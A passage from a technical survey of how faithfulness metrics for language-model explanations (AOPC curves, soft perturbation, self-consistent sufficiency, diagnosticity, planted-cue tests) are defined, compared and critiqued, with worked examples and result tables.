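| Distribution over the next token | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary | Registers changes that don't affect the answer |
| Whether the answer flips | Text | Misses every change too small to flip it |
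| Similarity between the new text and the old | Text | Depends on the similarity measure |

The last two rows suit closed models that return text without probabilities. MExGen (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) scores parts of a document by their influence on a summary or answer, using functions called scalarizers to turn output text into a number. Another option is to run each shortened prompt many times and count how often the original answer returns, but a precise estimate requires many runs. With 20 runs and a true frequency of 0.90, the standard error is about 0.07, so a drop of 0.05 would be too small to detect reliably.

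Recording only whether a model's answer flips may lose less information than expected, at least when the score is based on many texts. The Correlational Counterfactual Test checks whether explanations tend to mention the edits that most affect a model's answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, a study of 75 models, introduces a version that needs no token probabilities and reports that its scores explain most of the variance in the original test's scores.

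When a model reasons in text before answering, the researcher must also decide whether to keep the original reasoning or have the model reason again each time the prompt is shortened. If the original reasoning is kept, it may already repeat the evidence removed from the prompt, in which case the answer will hardly change. If the model reasons again each time, the curve covers the whole process but varies from run to run. Either choice is defensible, but the two curves measure different things, so the write-up has to state which one it shows.

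### Instructions and long prompts

A prompt usually contains both a passage to be judged and instructions about the reply. If a removal step deletes "respond only with Positive or Negative", the model may begin with "This review…", and the probability of "Positive" as the next token falls sharply. The curve then shows a large drop caused by the change in format. The simplest remedy is to rank and remove only the tokens of the passage, leaving the instructions, the question and the chat markers intact. The score then measures only which parts of the passage mattered, given those instructions.

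A model may not keep to the answer format even when its instructions are intact. Huang and Chan had to end every Llama prompt with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because otherwise the model might not answer in one word during the deletion tests. Mistral didn't need the marker.

The main problem with long prompts is computing time. On film reviews, Huang and Chan found that an attribution method that silences one token at a time in an 8-billion-parameter Llama took 45 seconds per text, compared with a third of a second for attention weights. Grouping tokens into sentences reduces the number of model runs. Each percentage on a grid also covers more text in a long prompt, where 1% of the tokens may be a whole sentence.

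### Highlights that show which source a model used

A model that answers a question about a supplied document can draw on the document or on what it memorised in training. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, built test cases in which the source of the answer is known. They asked a model a question without any document, then supplied a passage that contradicted its answer. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, so a good explanation should highlight it. In other cases they supplied an irrelevant passage, two passages that each contradicted the model's memory, or one irrelevant and one contradictory passage.

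They tested four explanation methods on five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Leave-one-out with a padding token, integrated gradients and attention are familiar methods. The fourth, MechLight, finds the attention head that most strongly supports the model's answer over the rival answer and highlights the words that head attends to most.

Alongside the known-source tests they computed both AOPC scores. With ℓ(z) = log p(a | z), the log-probability of the answer given input z:

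comprehensiveness AOPC = (1 / |K|) × Σ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x with the top k tokens masked)]

sufficiency AOPC = (1 / |K|) × Σ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(only the top k tokens kept)]

Both sums run over the sizes k in a grid K. For two datasets with short passages, averaging about 40 tokens, K is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 tokens. For two with passages of several hundred tokens, it is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5% of the input. Neither grid includes the untouched text. These are the results with one contradicting passage, for a short dataset and a long one:

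| Dataset | Method | Comprehensiveness, Qwen2.5-7B | Comprehensiveness, Pythia-6.9B | Sufficiency, Qwen2.5-7B | Sufficiency, Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital | Leave-one-out | 122.7 | 113.6 | 150.6 | 147.1 |
| World Capital | Integrated gradients | 118.0 | 114.5 | 149.3 | 147.8 |
| World Capital | Attention | 127.9 | 96.4 | 153.8 | 151.1 |
| World Capital | MechLight | 119.3 | 104.2 | 151.6 | 151.9 |
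| Fakepedia | Leave-one-out | 843.7 | 815.6 | 1,047.2 | 1,100.2 |
| Fakepedia | Integrated gradients | 834.6 | 811.1 | 1,053.0 | 1,111.5 |
| Fakepedia | Attention | 849.1 | 614.1 | 1,028.2 | 1,115.6 |
| Fakepedia | MechLight | 819.0 | 691.1 | 1,019.6 | 1,108.9 |

The scale of the scores is puzzling because a mean fall of 120 in natural log-probability would divide the answer's probability by about 10⁵². The paper doesn't explain the numbers, so only comparisons within a column for one dataset seem safe. On comprehensiveness, attention ranks first for Qwen and last for Pythia on both datasets. But for Qwen on World Capital, attention ranks last on sufficiency, another case where a method does well on one curve and badly on the other.

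The sufficiency scores barely separate the methods. Within each column they differ by about 3% or less, whereas Pythia's comprehensiveness scores differ by 17% or more. Keeping only five tokens out of 40, or 5% of a long document, probably ruins the prompt no matter which tokens remain. A wider grid would help, as would a random ranking, which the published scores lack.

The results of the known-source tests differed from the AOPC scores. Integrated gradients and attention hardly distinguished answers taken from the passage from answers taken from memory. Their top five importance scores reduced uncertainty about the source by about 9%, compared with typically about 20% for leave-one-out and 16% for MechLight. This surprised Sun and colleagues because integrated gradients and attention had done well on faithfulness.

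Part of the reason may be that the formulas mask tokens anywhere in the input, including the question. Sun and colleagues looked at 50 cases per dataset in which the model copied its answer from the passage and the highlights missed it. In about half of the World Capital cases, the highlights fell on question words such as "what". Masking the question reliably lowers the probability of the answer, so such a ranking can get a high comprehensiveness score. The ranking may be faithful, since the answer does depend on the question, but it doesn't show the user which source the model used. Restricting the removals to the passage would make the test better suited to identifying that source.

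When the input contained two long passages, the methods also favoured one position. Leave-one-out and integrated gradients favoured the second passage, while attention and MechLight favoured the first, and swapping the passages did not change this. Some of this could reflect how these models process text. But the two groups of methods favour opposite positions on the same models, so at least one group must be adding its own bias.

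### Masking in proportion to importance

Both AOPC scores remove or keep whole tokens and use the importance scores only to rank them. Two methods that pick "like" and "movie" as the top two words get the same result when those two words are removed or kept, even if one method scores them 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.5 and 0.5. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) object to ignoring these differences and to the strange inputs that removing whole tokens creates. They instead propose soft perturbation, which masks part of each token's vector.

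For token i with vector xᵢ and importance aᵢ between 0 and 1, they compute:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, and each element of eᵢ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. In the sufficiency test, q = aᵢ, so a token with importance 0.8 keeps about 80% of its vector's elements. In the comprehensiveness test, q = 1 − aᵢ, so the same token keeps about 20%.

They then scale the result by the model's response to an input of zeros, much like the empty-text correction for ordinary scores. Let D be the fall in the predicted class's probability on the masked text and D₀ the fall when every vector is zero, with negative falls counted as zero. Their formulas reduce to:

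soft normalised sufficiency (Soft-NS) = 1 − D / D₀, with important tokens mostly kept

soft normalised comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) = D / D₀, with important tokens mostly removed

Higher is better for both. No one has to choose a rationale length, because every token takes part according to its score.

Zhao and Aletras compared the soft and hard versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency by diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a metric rates a real attribution as more faithful than a random one. They used five attribution methods, four datasets and BERT-family classifiers. Average diagnosticity was 0.529 for soft comprehensiveness and 0.394 for the hard version, and 0.462 for soft sufficiency and 0.349 for the hard version. The soft version had higher diagnosticity in 16 of 18 comparisons.

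The gain is consistent, but three of the four averages are below 0.5, the score expected from random choice, and the fourth is barely above it. Ties may partly explain these low averages. Setting negative falls to zero gives many explanations the same score, and the diagnosticity formula counts only cases where the real explanation scores higher. Soft masks produce more varied outputs and so fewer ties, which would raise diagnosticity even if the metric were no better at identifying faithful explanations.

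Nor do soft masks fully solve the problem of strange inputs, since a partly zeroed vector, like a zero vector, belongs to no word.

### Soft scores for generated text

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, applied soft perturbation to generative models. They first treated the next token as a class label and found that its probability fell almost to zero under nearly any masking. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, even a modest disturbance can change the predicted word, so every explanation looks equally comprehensive and equally insufficient.

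So they compared whole next-token distributions, using the Hellinger distance:

H(P, P′) = √[½ × Σ (√pᵥ − √p′ᵥ)²], summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. Both soft scores use it in place of the drop in probability. For long outputs, Zhao and Shan computed the scores at every fifth generated token and averaged them.

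The Hellinger distance solves the sensitivity problem by measuring change across the whole output distribution instead of only in the probability of the generated word. Suppose a model gives "Paris" 0.5 and "Lyon" 0.5, and after masking gives "Paris" 0.5 and "Nice" 0.5. The probability of "Paris" hasn't changed, yet the Hellinger distance is 0.71. A researcher who wants to know why the model wrote "Paris" would mostly be measuring changes in the probabilities of other words.

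ReAGent itself is an attribution method that needs only the model's output probabilities:

1. Give every prompt token a random score.
2. Pick 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with words suggested by RoBERTa.
3. If the target token's probability falls, raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the others. If it rises, do the reverse.
4. Repeat until the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores can be replaced and the target is still among the model's three likeliest tokens.

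The method stops once its ranking passes a reservation test with fluent replacements, a version of the test later used to evaluate the ranking.

ReAGent was the only one of eight methods that consistently beat random scores on six GPT and OPT models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. On a task with one target word, such as a capital city hinted at earlier in the prompt, its Soft-NC, expressed as the logarithm of the ratio to the random score, averaged 5.40, against 1.87 for integrated gradients. If these are natural logarithms, 5.40 corresponds to about 220 times the random score, so the random score was probably too close to zero for the ratio to be informative.

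*Noiser* (2025), which presents another attribution method for language models, uses the sum of Soft-NS and Soft-NC as its faithfulness score. Like a difference between the two scores, the sum doesn't show which test an explanation did well on. It also compounds a flaw that Huang and Chan found in both scores.

### Why larger scores looked more faithful

In soft perturbation, the importance scores rank the tokens and also set how much of the input is kept. If two methods rank the words of a 100-word review identically but their scores average 0.6 and 0.2, the sufficiency test keeps about 60 words' worth of information for the first method and 20 for the second, so the first will nearly always score higher.

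The comprehensiveness test has the same bias, because larger scores there remove more of the input. For example, a hypothetical model's output is the sum of contributions from five words, worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the masks remove whole words. On average, Soft-NS and Soft-NC then both equal the sum of each word's contribution times its importance score.

| Method | Importance scores | Mean | Soft-NS and Soft-NC | Both scores after equalising the mean at 0.4 |
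|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| B | One third of A's scores | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.90 for every word | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

A and B rank the words identically, but A scores three times as high. C, which doesn't rank the words, scores higher than both. C is the soft counterpart of a rationale that highlights the whole text. Adding the two scores, as *Noiser* does, can't cancel a bias that raises both.

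Huang and Chan's remedy is to give every method the same expected retention, called π. They raise each importance score to a power α, chosen separately for each text and method so that the mean comes out right:

(1 / m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π, for a text of m tokens

They repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. In the invented example with π = 0.4, A needs α ≈ 2.09 and B needs α ≈ 0.56. C drops to last place with 0.40, which is what a random ranking would get.

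A and B still differ, at 0.59 and 0.46, even though their rankings are identical. Raising scores to a power preserves their order but not their relative spread, and B's scores end up flatter, ranging from 0.51 to 0.28, while A's range from 0.80 to 0.08. Huang and Chan want the metric to reward scores that behave like calibrated probabilities, so they partly intend this difference. For someone who cares only about the ranking, the difference is left-over bias. They could remove it by giving every method the same fixed set of scores, assigned in that method's own order, so that only the order affects the result.

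The correction mattered on real data. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept an expected 80 words, while most attribution methods kept between 8 and 21. Random scores therefore came second of eight on the original Soft-NS, with 0.132. Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention and kept 62 words, came first with 0.138. When retention was equal, random scores came last on average sufficiency across five datasets for both Llama and Mistral, and Grad-ELLM fell to seventh of nine.

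The corrected results are less clear for comprehensiveness. Grad-ELLM had the highest average for both models, but Huang and Chan had used these same scores to choose how many layers it uses for each dataset and model. Random scores still outperformed three of the eight attribution methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods outperformed random scores only when more than half the input's information was involved. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order.

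### Highlights that models give for their own answers

Users can also ask a chat model which words led to its answer. Its reply is a rationale, so the same two tests apply, with some changes to the procedure. The model has to answer the shortened prompt in a new session, because the original session still contains the full text and the model's explanation, and the model would probably repeat its answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) requires a separate session for its consistency checks. In one of its examples, a model judges a résumé and then edits it so that the recommendation should reverse. The explanation counts as faithful if the model, given the edited résumé in a new session, reverses its recommendation.

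A list of words without scores gives only one point on each curve, so the researcher has to ask for a ranking to get a whole curve. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asks for a ranking of the three factors that a model cites as most important. It changes or blanks out factors and records whether the decision changes (necessity) or stays the same (sufficiency), so it works on closed models. A small pilot asked GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off, to rank every factor. Scores tended to fall with the stated rank, as they should if the ranking is informative. The pattern was similar for both ways of altering a factor, though the stronger alterations gave higher necessity scores.

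Researchers can compare these highlights with human rationales and attribution scores, taking the same number of words from each. The human rationale is an important control because models tend to pick the words a person would pick. If the model's highlights and the human rationale score the same, the model may have listed the words that usually matter in such texts, without using any information about how it made its own decision.

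*Mind the Gap* examined highlights and counterfactual explanations from models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. It found that the explanations largely matched human judgement, but that there was a gap between the models' apparent and actual reasoning. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* found that faithfulness depends on the model, the kind of explanation and the task. So a model's own highlights are not consistently more or less faithful than attribution scores, and the two have to be compared again for each new model and task.

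*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether perturbation tests suit self-explanations at all. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, deleting a comma can change the output, and asking for an explanation may change the decision it is meant to explain. These are good reasons to add controls, but they don't seem to rule the tests out. Rerunning the original prompt shows how often the answer changes without any edit, and deleting random words shows how often it changes after an arbitrary one. If the answer changes in 10% of reruns, 15% of random deletions and 60% of deletions of the words the explanation cites, those words clearly matter. The last objection is harder to meet, but asking for the explanation only after the model has answered at least keeps the request from influencing the answer.

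### Sufficient for which inputs?

Many explanations do not highlight words that could be kept or deleted, so the reservation curve has no direct equivalent for them. For example, a model might write that a transaction looks fraudulent because the amount is high and the location is far from the cardholder's home.

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, extend sufficiency to such cases. For highlighted words, they consider all the inputs that contain the same words and ask whether the model's output over those inputs matches its output for the original. For free text, they consider all the inputs that could have received the same explanation. If e is the explanation of input x, it is sufficient when:

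p(y | x) = average of p(y | x′), over inputs x′ drawn from p(x′ | e)

Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on the model's average output over inputs that share the explanation, and that average depends on how likely each input is. If the model's output varies among these inputs, the explanation can provably be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the explanation is that it contains "superb". If nearly all reviews with "superb" are sincere and also get 0.90, the explanation is sufficient. If half of them are sarcastic and get 0.10 from the same model, the average is 0.50 and the same explanation is insufficient.

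This also applies to ordinary reservation curves. Deleting every word outside the rationale amounts to choosing a distribution that contains only the stripped text, and filling the gaps with BERT's suggestions amounts to choosing a different one. Two operators can therefore give different sufficiency scores even when both scores are measured correctly.

Free-text explanations come with no obvious distribution, so Nguyen and colleagues let the model supply it. Their metric, SCSuff (for self-consistent sufficiency), works as Nguyen and colleagues describe:

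1. The model performs the task on the original input.
2. It explains its output.
3. Given the explanation, it writes alternative inputs that would fit.
4. It performs the task on each alternative.
5. An information-theoretic measure compares the new outputs with the original one.

In the fraud example, the model would generate other transactions with a high amount and a distant location. If it then classifies half of them as legitimate, the explanation left out something that the original decision depended on. The test should favour the model, since the model chooses which inputs its explanation describes. Even so, its explanations were generally insufficient.

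SCSuff agreed with older tests that plant a known hint in the prompt, where those tests apply. Its scores were only weakly correlated with a model's size, accuracy or output entropy. An earlier version of the paper, *Sufficiency is Relative*, described the scores as uncorrelated with these factors and concluded that improving them would take something other than scale. Nguyen and colleagues could also predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal state at the final token, which might allow a system to flag poor explanations without generating alternatives.

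A low SCSuff score may mean either that the explanation omits something or that the model is bad at writing inputs that fit it. High scores can also mislead. An explanation that repeats the whole input scores high because it leaves no room for alternative inputs, just as a rationale containing the full text does. An explanation that restates the verdict might also score high. If a model is told that a transaction "is clearly fraudulent", it will invent fraudulent transactions and classify them as fraud, so the score will be excellent even though the explanation gave no reason.

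## Testing the metrics themselves

If an explanation that gives no reason can still get an excellent score, the metrics need checking too. Metrics are needed because the true explanation of a prediction is unknown, so their scores can't be checked against it. Researchers have therefore looked for cases in which they know part of the true explanation, or at least know that one explanation should score better than another.

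### Preferring real explanations to random ones

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) opens with an example in which four attribution methods explain a classifier's prediction on a one-line film review. Leave-one-out scored best on sufficiency and LIME scored worst, but the two swapped places on a metric that counts how many words must be removed before the prediction changes. Shanklin and colleagues would say that the two metrics may be testing different claims, but Chan and colleagues wanted to know which one to trust.

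They define the diagnosticity of a metric F as follows, where u and v are two explanations of the same prediction:

D(F) = P(F rates u above v | u is more faithful than v)

Estimating this requires pairs of explanations, u and v, in which u is more faithful. Chan and colleagues prove that if u is more faithful with probability above 1 − ε in every pair, the estimate is off by less than ε. They took u from an attribution method and made v by giving each token a random score between 0 and 1. For each of three datasets and two classifiers (BERT and a small convolutional network, or CNN), they built 8,000 such pairs and tested six metrics.

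| Metric | What it measures | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Forward passes per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision flip, top token | Whether deleting the top token changes the predicted class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |
| Decision flip, share of tokens | Share of tokens to delete, in order, before the class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Sufficiency | Average drop when only the top tokens remain | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
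| Comprehensiveness | Average drop when the top tokens are gone | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Correlation | Whether deleting a more important token on its own does more damage | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Monotonicity | Whether the probability rises as tokens return, least important first | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, whose advantage over monotonicity is mostly speed. Monotonicity had the highest diagnosticity in three of the six combinations of dataset and classifier, comprehensiveness in the other three, and sufficiency in none. The recommended metrics are faster because they use ERASER's five bins and so need only five passes through the model. A full grid would take about as much computation as monotonicity.

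The first metric's 8% is far below a coin toss mostly because of ties. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) reports that deleting LIME's top word changed a sentiment classifier's prediction in 25.5% of texts, compared with 3.4% for a random word. If the two events are independent, only LIME's word changes the prediction in about 25% of texts, and only the random word does in about 2.5%. The metric would then have a diagnosticity of 25%, although it would favour LIME in nine out of ten untied cases. It is too coarse to be much use on a single text because it produces so many ties.

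The other decision-flip metric has the same weakness as Crothers and colleagues' fidelity score: on some texts the prediction never changes, however good the ranking.

All of these figures depend on the assumption that attribution methods are more faithful than random scores. Chan and colleagues argue that this is very likely because the methods use information about the model and the random scores don't. That is reasonable, but a method can use this information badly, and the proof doesn't establish how large ε is. The pairs also favour removal metrics, because Chan and colleagues drew u at random from six methods, two of which, LIME and leave-one-out, compute their scores by removing words.

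Even if the assumption holds, high diagnosticity is weak evidence that a metric measures faithfulness. A metric could count how many of the top-ranked words appear in a dictionary of sentiment words, without ever running the model. On film reviews, it would usually score real attributions above random ones, so it would have high diagnosticity while measuring only plausibility. People mostly use these metrics to compare real attribution methods, such as LIME and integrated gradients, and a metric that can distinguish LIME from random numbers may not be able to distinguish LIME from integrated gradients.

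A harder test replaces the random explanation with one that is true of a different model. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did this for written explanations. They edited a language model's knowledge in two ways, so that both versions would answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one because it now stored her as a researcher and the other because it stored her as a lawyer. Each version's reason is false of the other version, and a good metric should detect this. None of the seven metrics tested was significantly better than 0.50 in all eight combinations of model and task. The most reliable, which checks whether the answer stays the same when the model's reasoning is paraphrased, was significantly better in five.

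Those metrics are not perturbation or reservation curves, so their poor results don't apply to the curves, but the effect of ties probably does. For example, one metric replaces the model's reasoning with dots. On the fact-checking task, its diagnosticity for one model was 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.824 when it recorded the change in probability.

The design itself assumes that the edits work. But on one task, the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one less than half the time.

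### Planting the answer

Another approach is to build texts in which the evidence has a known location. Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, join sentences of different classes into a "mosaic". To test an explanation of "positive", they might shuffle together two positive and two negative film reviews, all of which the classifier labels correctly on their own. Words in the positive reviews should get positive scores, and words in the negative ones should get negative scores. TextFocus is the share of the total attribution that follows this pattern:

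TextFocus = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

True positives (TP) are the sum of the positive scores in positive reviews, and true negatives (TN) are the sum of the negative scores in negative reviews. False positives (FP) are the sum of the positive scores in negative reviews, and false negatives (FN) are the sum of the negative scores in positive reviews. Each sentence's scores are divided by its length, and the sums use the absolute values of negative scores.

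In an invented mosaic of "superb acting" and "dull plot", the four words have scores of 0.6, −0.1, −0.4 and 0.1, in that order. TP is then 0.30, FN is 0.05, TN is 0.20 and FP is 0.05. TP and TN together make up 0.50 of the 0.60 total, or about 0.83.

Mariotti and colleagues tested six attribution methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Integrated gradients averaged between 0.83 and 0.94 on three datasets and LIME between 0.85 and 0.90. The other four methods scored about 0.5, which is chance level. As a check, they ran integrated gradients on a network with random weights, and its average fell from 0.91 to 0.51.

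The test is coarse, since a method that highlighted only "the" in each positive review would get a perfect score. It also assumes that evidence for a label appears only in reviews with that label, but a positive review can contain criticism.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted invented tokens into extra training examples, where the tokens alone determined the label, so they knew exactly which words an explanation should identify. In the simplest version, one token means "negative" and another means "positive". In a second version, the token counts only if a certain other token is also present. In a third, the order of two tokens determines the label.

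They then checked that the model had learned the shortcut. Models trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts whose labels depended only on the inserted tokens. Models trained without it were 50% accurate. A faithful ranking should therefore put the inserted tokens first. The table shows the share of inserted tokens that each method ranked at the top for long IMDB film reviews. LSTM is an older kind of recurrent network.

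| Model | Method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT | Input × gradient | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LSTM | Gradient size | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM | Input × gradient | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
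| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Gradient size was the best method for BERT but among the worst for the LSTM on two-token shortcuts. For BERT, averaging the gradient's elements instead of measuring its size cut the share of shortcut tokens found to between 0.34 and 0.46.

That averaged gradient is also the version that scored about 0.5 on TextFocus. Both results would make sense if the gradient's size is informative but the sign of its average is close to random. The key token would then rank at the top about half the time and at the bottom otherwise. Chan and colleagues used the averaged gradient as one of their six "relatively faithful" methods. If it beats random scores only half the time, about one pair in twelve has the wrong explanation marked as better. That is an error of up to eight percentage points, while the top three metrics differ by at most 3.4 points.

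### Do the curves agree with the known answer?

Neither study plotted the curves, but other published scores allow a rough comparison. *LLM Explainability via Attributive Masking Learning* (Barkan, Toib and colleagues, 2024) reports comprehensiveness AOPC for DistilBERT classifiers on the same datasets that Mariotti and colleagues used.

| Method | TextFocus, SST-2 | Comprehensiveness AOPC, SST-2 | TextFocus, IMDB | Comprehensiveness AOPC, IMDB |
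|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.229 | 0.830 | 0.330 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.162 | 0.852 | 0.053 |
| Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | 0.167 | about 0.5 | 0.175 |
| DeepLIFT | about 0.5 | 0.098 | about 0.5 | 0.078 |
| Input × gradient | about 0.5 | 0.066 | about 0.5 | 0.049 |

The two tests give similar results for integrated gradients but opposite results for LIME on IMDB, where LIME has the highest TextFocus score and nearly the lowest comprehensiveness. LIME's settings may be the cause, because long texts need many sampled deletions. Bastings and colleagues found that going from 100 to 1,000 samples raised LIME's result on IMDB's ordered pairs from 0.44 to 0.70 for BERT. The IMDB mosaics also used only shorter reviews, and the classifiers may not have been identical. The mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the curve is wrong, but it is a reason to run both tests on one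 model.

The results for gradient size conflict more clearly. It was the best method for finding shortcuts in BERT, but removal tests on similar models usually place it well below LIME. This is probably because gradient size has no sign. The sign hardly matters for an inserted token, which is overwhelming evidence for one class. But an ordinary review contains words that support each class, and ranking by size mixes them, which weakens the early part of the perturbation curve.

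This also limits how far results from planted cues generalize. A shortcut that makes a model nearly 100% accurate is stronger than most real evidence, and it has no duplicates elsewhere in the text. The results are directly useful for real shortcuts of this kind, such as the rating "3 out of 10" in a film review, but they are of little use for predictions that rest on a dozen weak hints. Bastings and colleagues warn that success on the one-token shortcut doesn't predict success on the two-token ones, even for the same model.

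### Searching for the best possible score

Zhou and Shah ask why anyone uses LIME if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, since a program could search for the ranking with the best score. They say that an explanation "solves" a metric if no other explanation of that input scores higher. Leave-one-out already solves some metrics, including the top-token flip metric and any other test that deletes a single word in the same way. It also solves a rank version of the correlation metric, because that metric compares an explanation's scores with the same drops that leave-one-out uses as its scores.

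For the two curves, they used a beam search that kept the 100 partial rankings with the largest gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They tested it on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, using film-review sentences that averaged 19 words. Edin and colleagues later used a similar search for normalisation.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness AOPC | Sufficiency AOPC | Top-word flips | Share deleted before a flip | Monotonicity |
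|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.423 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.342 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.458 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.468 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 0.396 |
| Gradient size | 0.327 | 0.108 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.521 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.599 |

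The search scored best on both metrics it targeted and took slightly less time than LIME. When it kept only one partial ranking, it still scored better than LIME and ran more than ten times faster.

Oddly, random scores do best in the last column. Zhou and Shah attribute this to words that count against the prediction, which a signed ranking places at the bottom, so they are restored first. In the review "dull plot but superb acting", restoring words from least to most important changes the probability of "positive" from 0.50 to 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and finally 0.90. A good ranking should produce this early dip, but the dip reduces the rank correlation to 0.43. With a random order, the probability tends to rise more steadily. Chan and colleagues correlate the probabilities with the importance scores themselves, not with the order, which may be why their version did well on diagnosticity.

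Zhou and Shah also checked whether the search overfits to quirks of the model. If a ranking depends on a few unusual combinations of words, shuffling it slightly should sharply lower its score. They added random noise to the ranks, and the search's comprehensiveness fell a little faster than that of the other methods but stayed the highest. They conclude that the search overfits slightly at most.

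In their most informative test, they gave the reviews random labels, so that the original words were useless for predicting the label, and then planted a cue to the label. The cue was a single word such as "terrible", a short sentence such as "A total waste of time", or a set of small substitutions throughout the text, such as "a" for one label and "the" for the other. In some versions both classes received a cue, and in others only one did. The table shows the share of planted words among the top-ranked words.

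| Explanation | Word, both classes | Word, one class | Sentence, both classes | Sentence, one class | Substitutions, both classes | Substitutions, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Gradient size | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

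The explanation optimised for the curves found single words perfectly but missed a third of the planted sentences' words when both classes had a cue. Zhou and Shah attribute the misses to a mismatch between the test and the model. If only positive texts carry a planted sentence, removing it leaves a text that looks exactly like a negative one, so the prediction changes. If both classes carry one, removing it leaves a text with no cue. The training data contained no such texts, so the model's prediction may not switch to the other class.

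The answer key may account for part of the shortfall, however, because it counts every word of "A total waste of time" as a cue, and the model could recognise the sentence from "waste" alone. In that case, a ranking that correctly put "of" near the bottom would lose marks.

### Training an explainer on the metric

A search starts afresh for every text. Attributive Masking Learning (AML), the method that Barkan and colleagues introduce, trains a second network to produce the scores directly. This network reads the text and the model's prediction and gives each token a score between 0 and 1. The token's vector is then blended with that of a mask token, so a score of 0.8 keeps 80% of the original. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

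1. The prediction changes when high-scoring tokens are kept and the rest are masked.
2. The prediction survives when the high-scoring tokens are masked instead.
3. The scores are high overall, which stops the network from keeping everything.

The first two penalties are close relatives of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. About 1,000 texts are enough for training. An optional second stage continues training on the single text to be explained. In both stages, Barkan and colleagues monitor the metric they intend to report and keep the version that scores best on it. These are the comprehensiveness AOPC scores on SST-2:

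| Explainer | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | BERT | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML, tuned on each text | 0.273 | 0.316 | 0.286 | 0.069 | 0.120 |
| AML, not tuned on each text | 0.100 | 0.169 | 0.140 | 0.053 | 0.091 |
| Zhou and Shah's search | 0.097 | 0.322 | 0.282 | – | – |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 0.205 | 0.242 | 0.208 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| LIME | 0.194 | 0.162 | 0.149 | – | – |

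Barkan and colleagues call the version of AML tuned on each text the new state of the art. It scores best in most of their comparisons, but the tuning selects each explanation by the same score used to evaluate it, so this mainly shows that the optimisation works. Without this tuning, AML scores worse than LIME on RoBERTa.

The search's score on RoBERTa is surprisingly low. In Zhou and Shah's own experiment it beat LIME on a RoBERTa classifier, but here it scores half as much. The search deletes whole words, while AML works with mask tokens, so a different replacement operator in the test could explain the result. If so, the search finds the best explanation only for one way of removing words.

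### Definition or proxy

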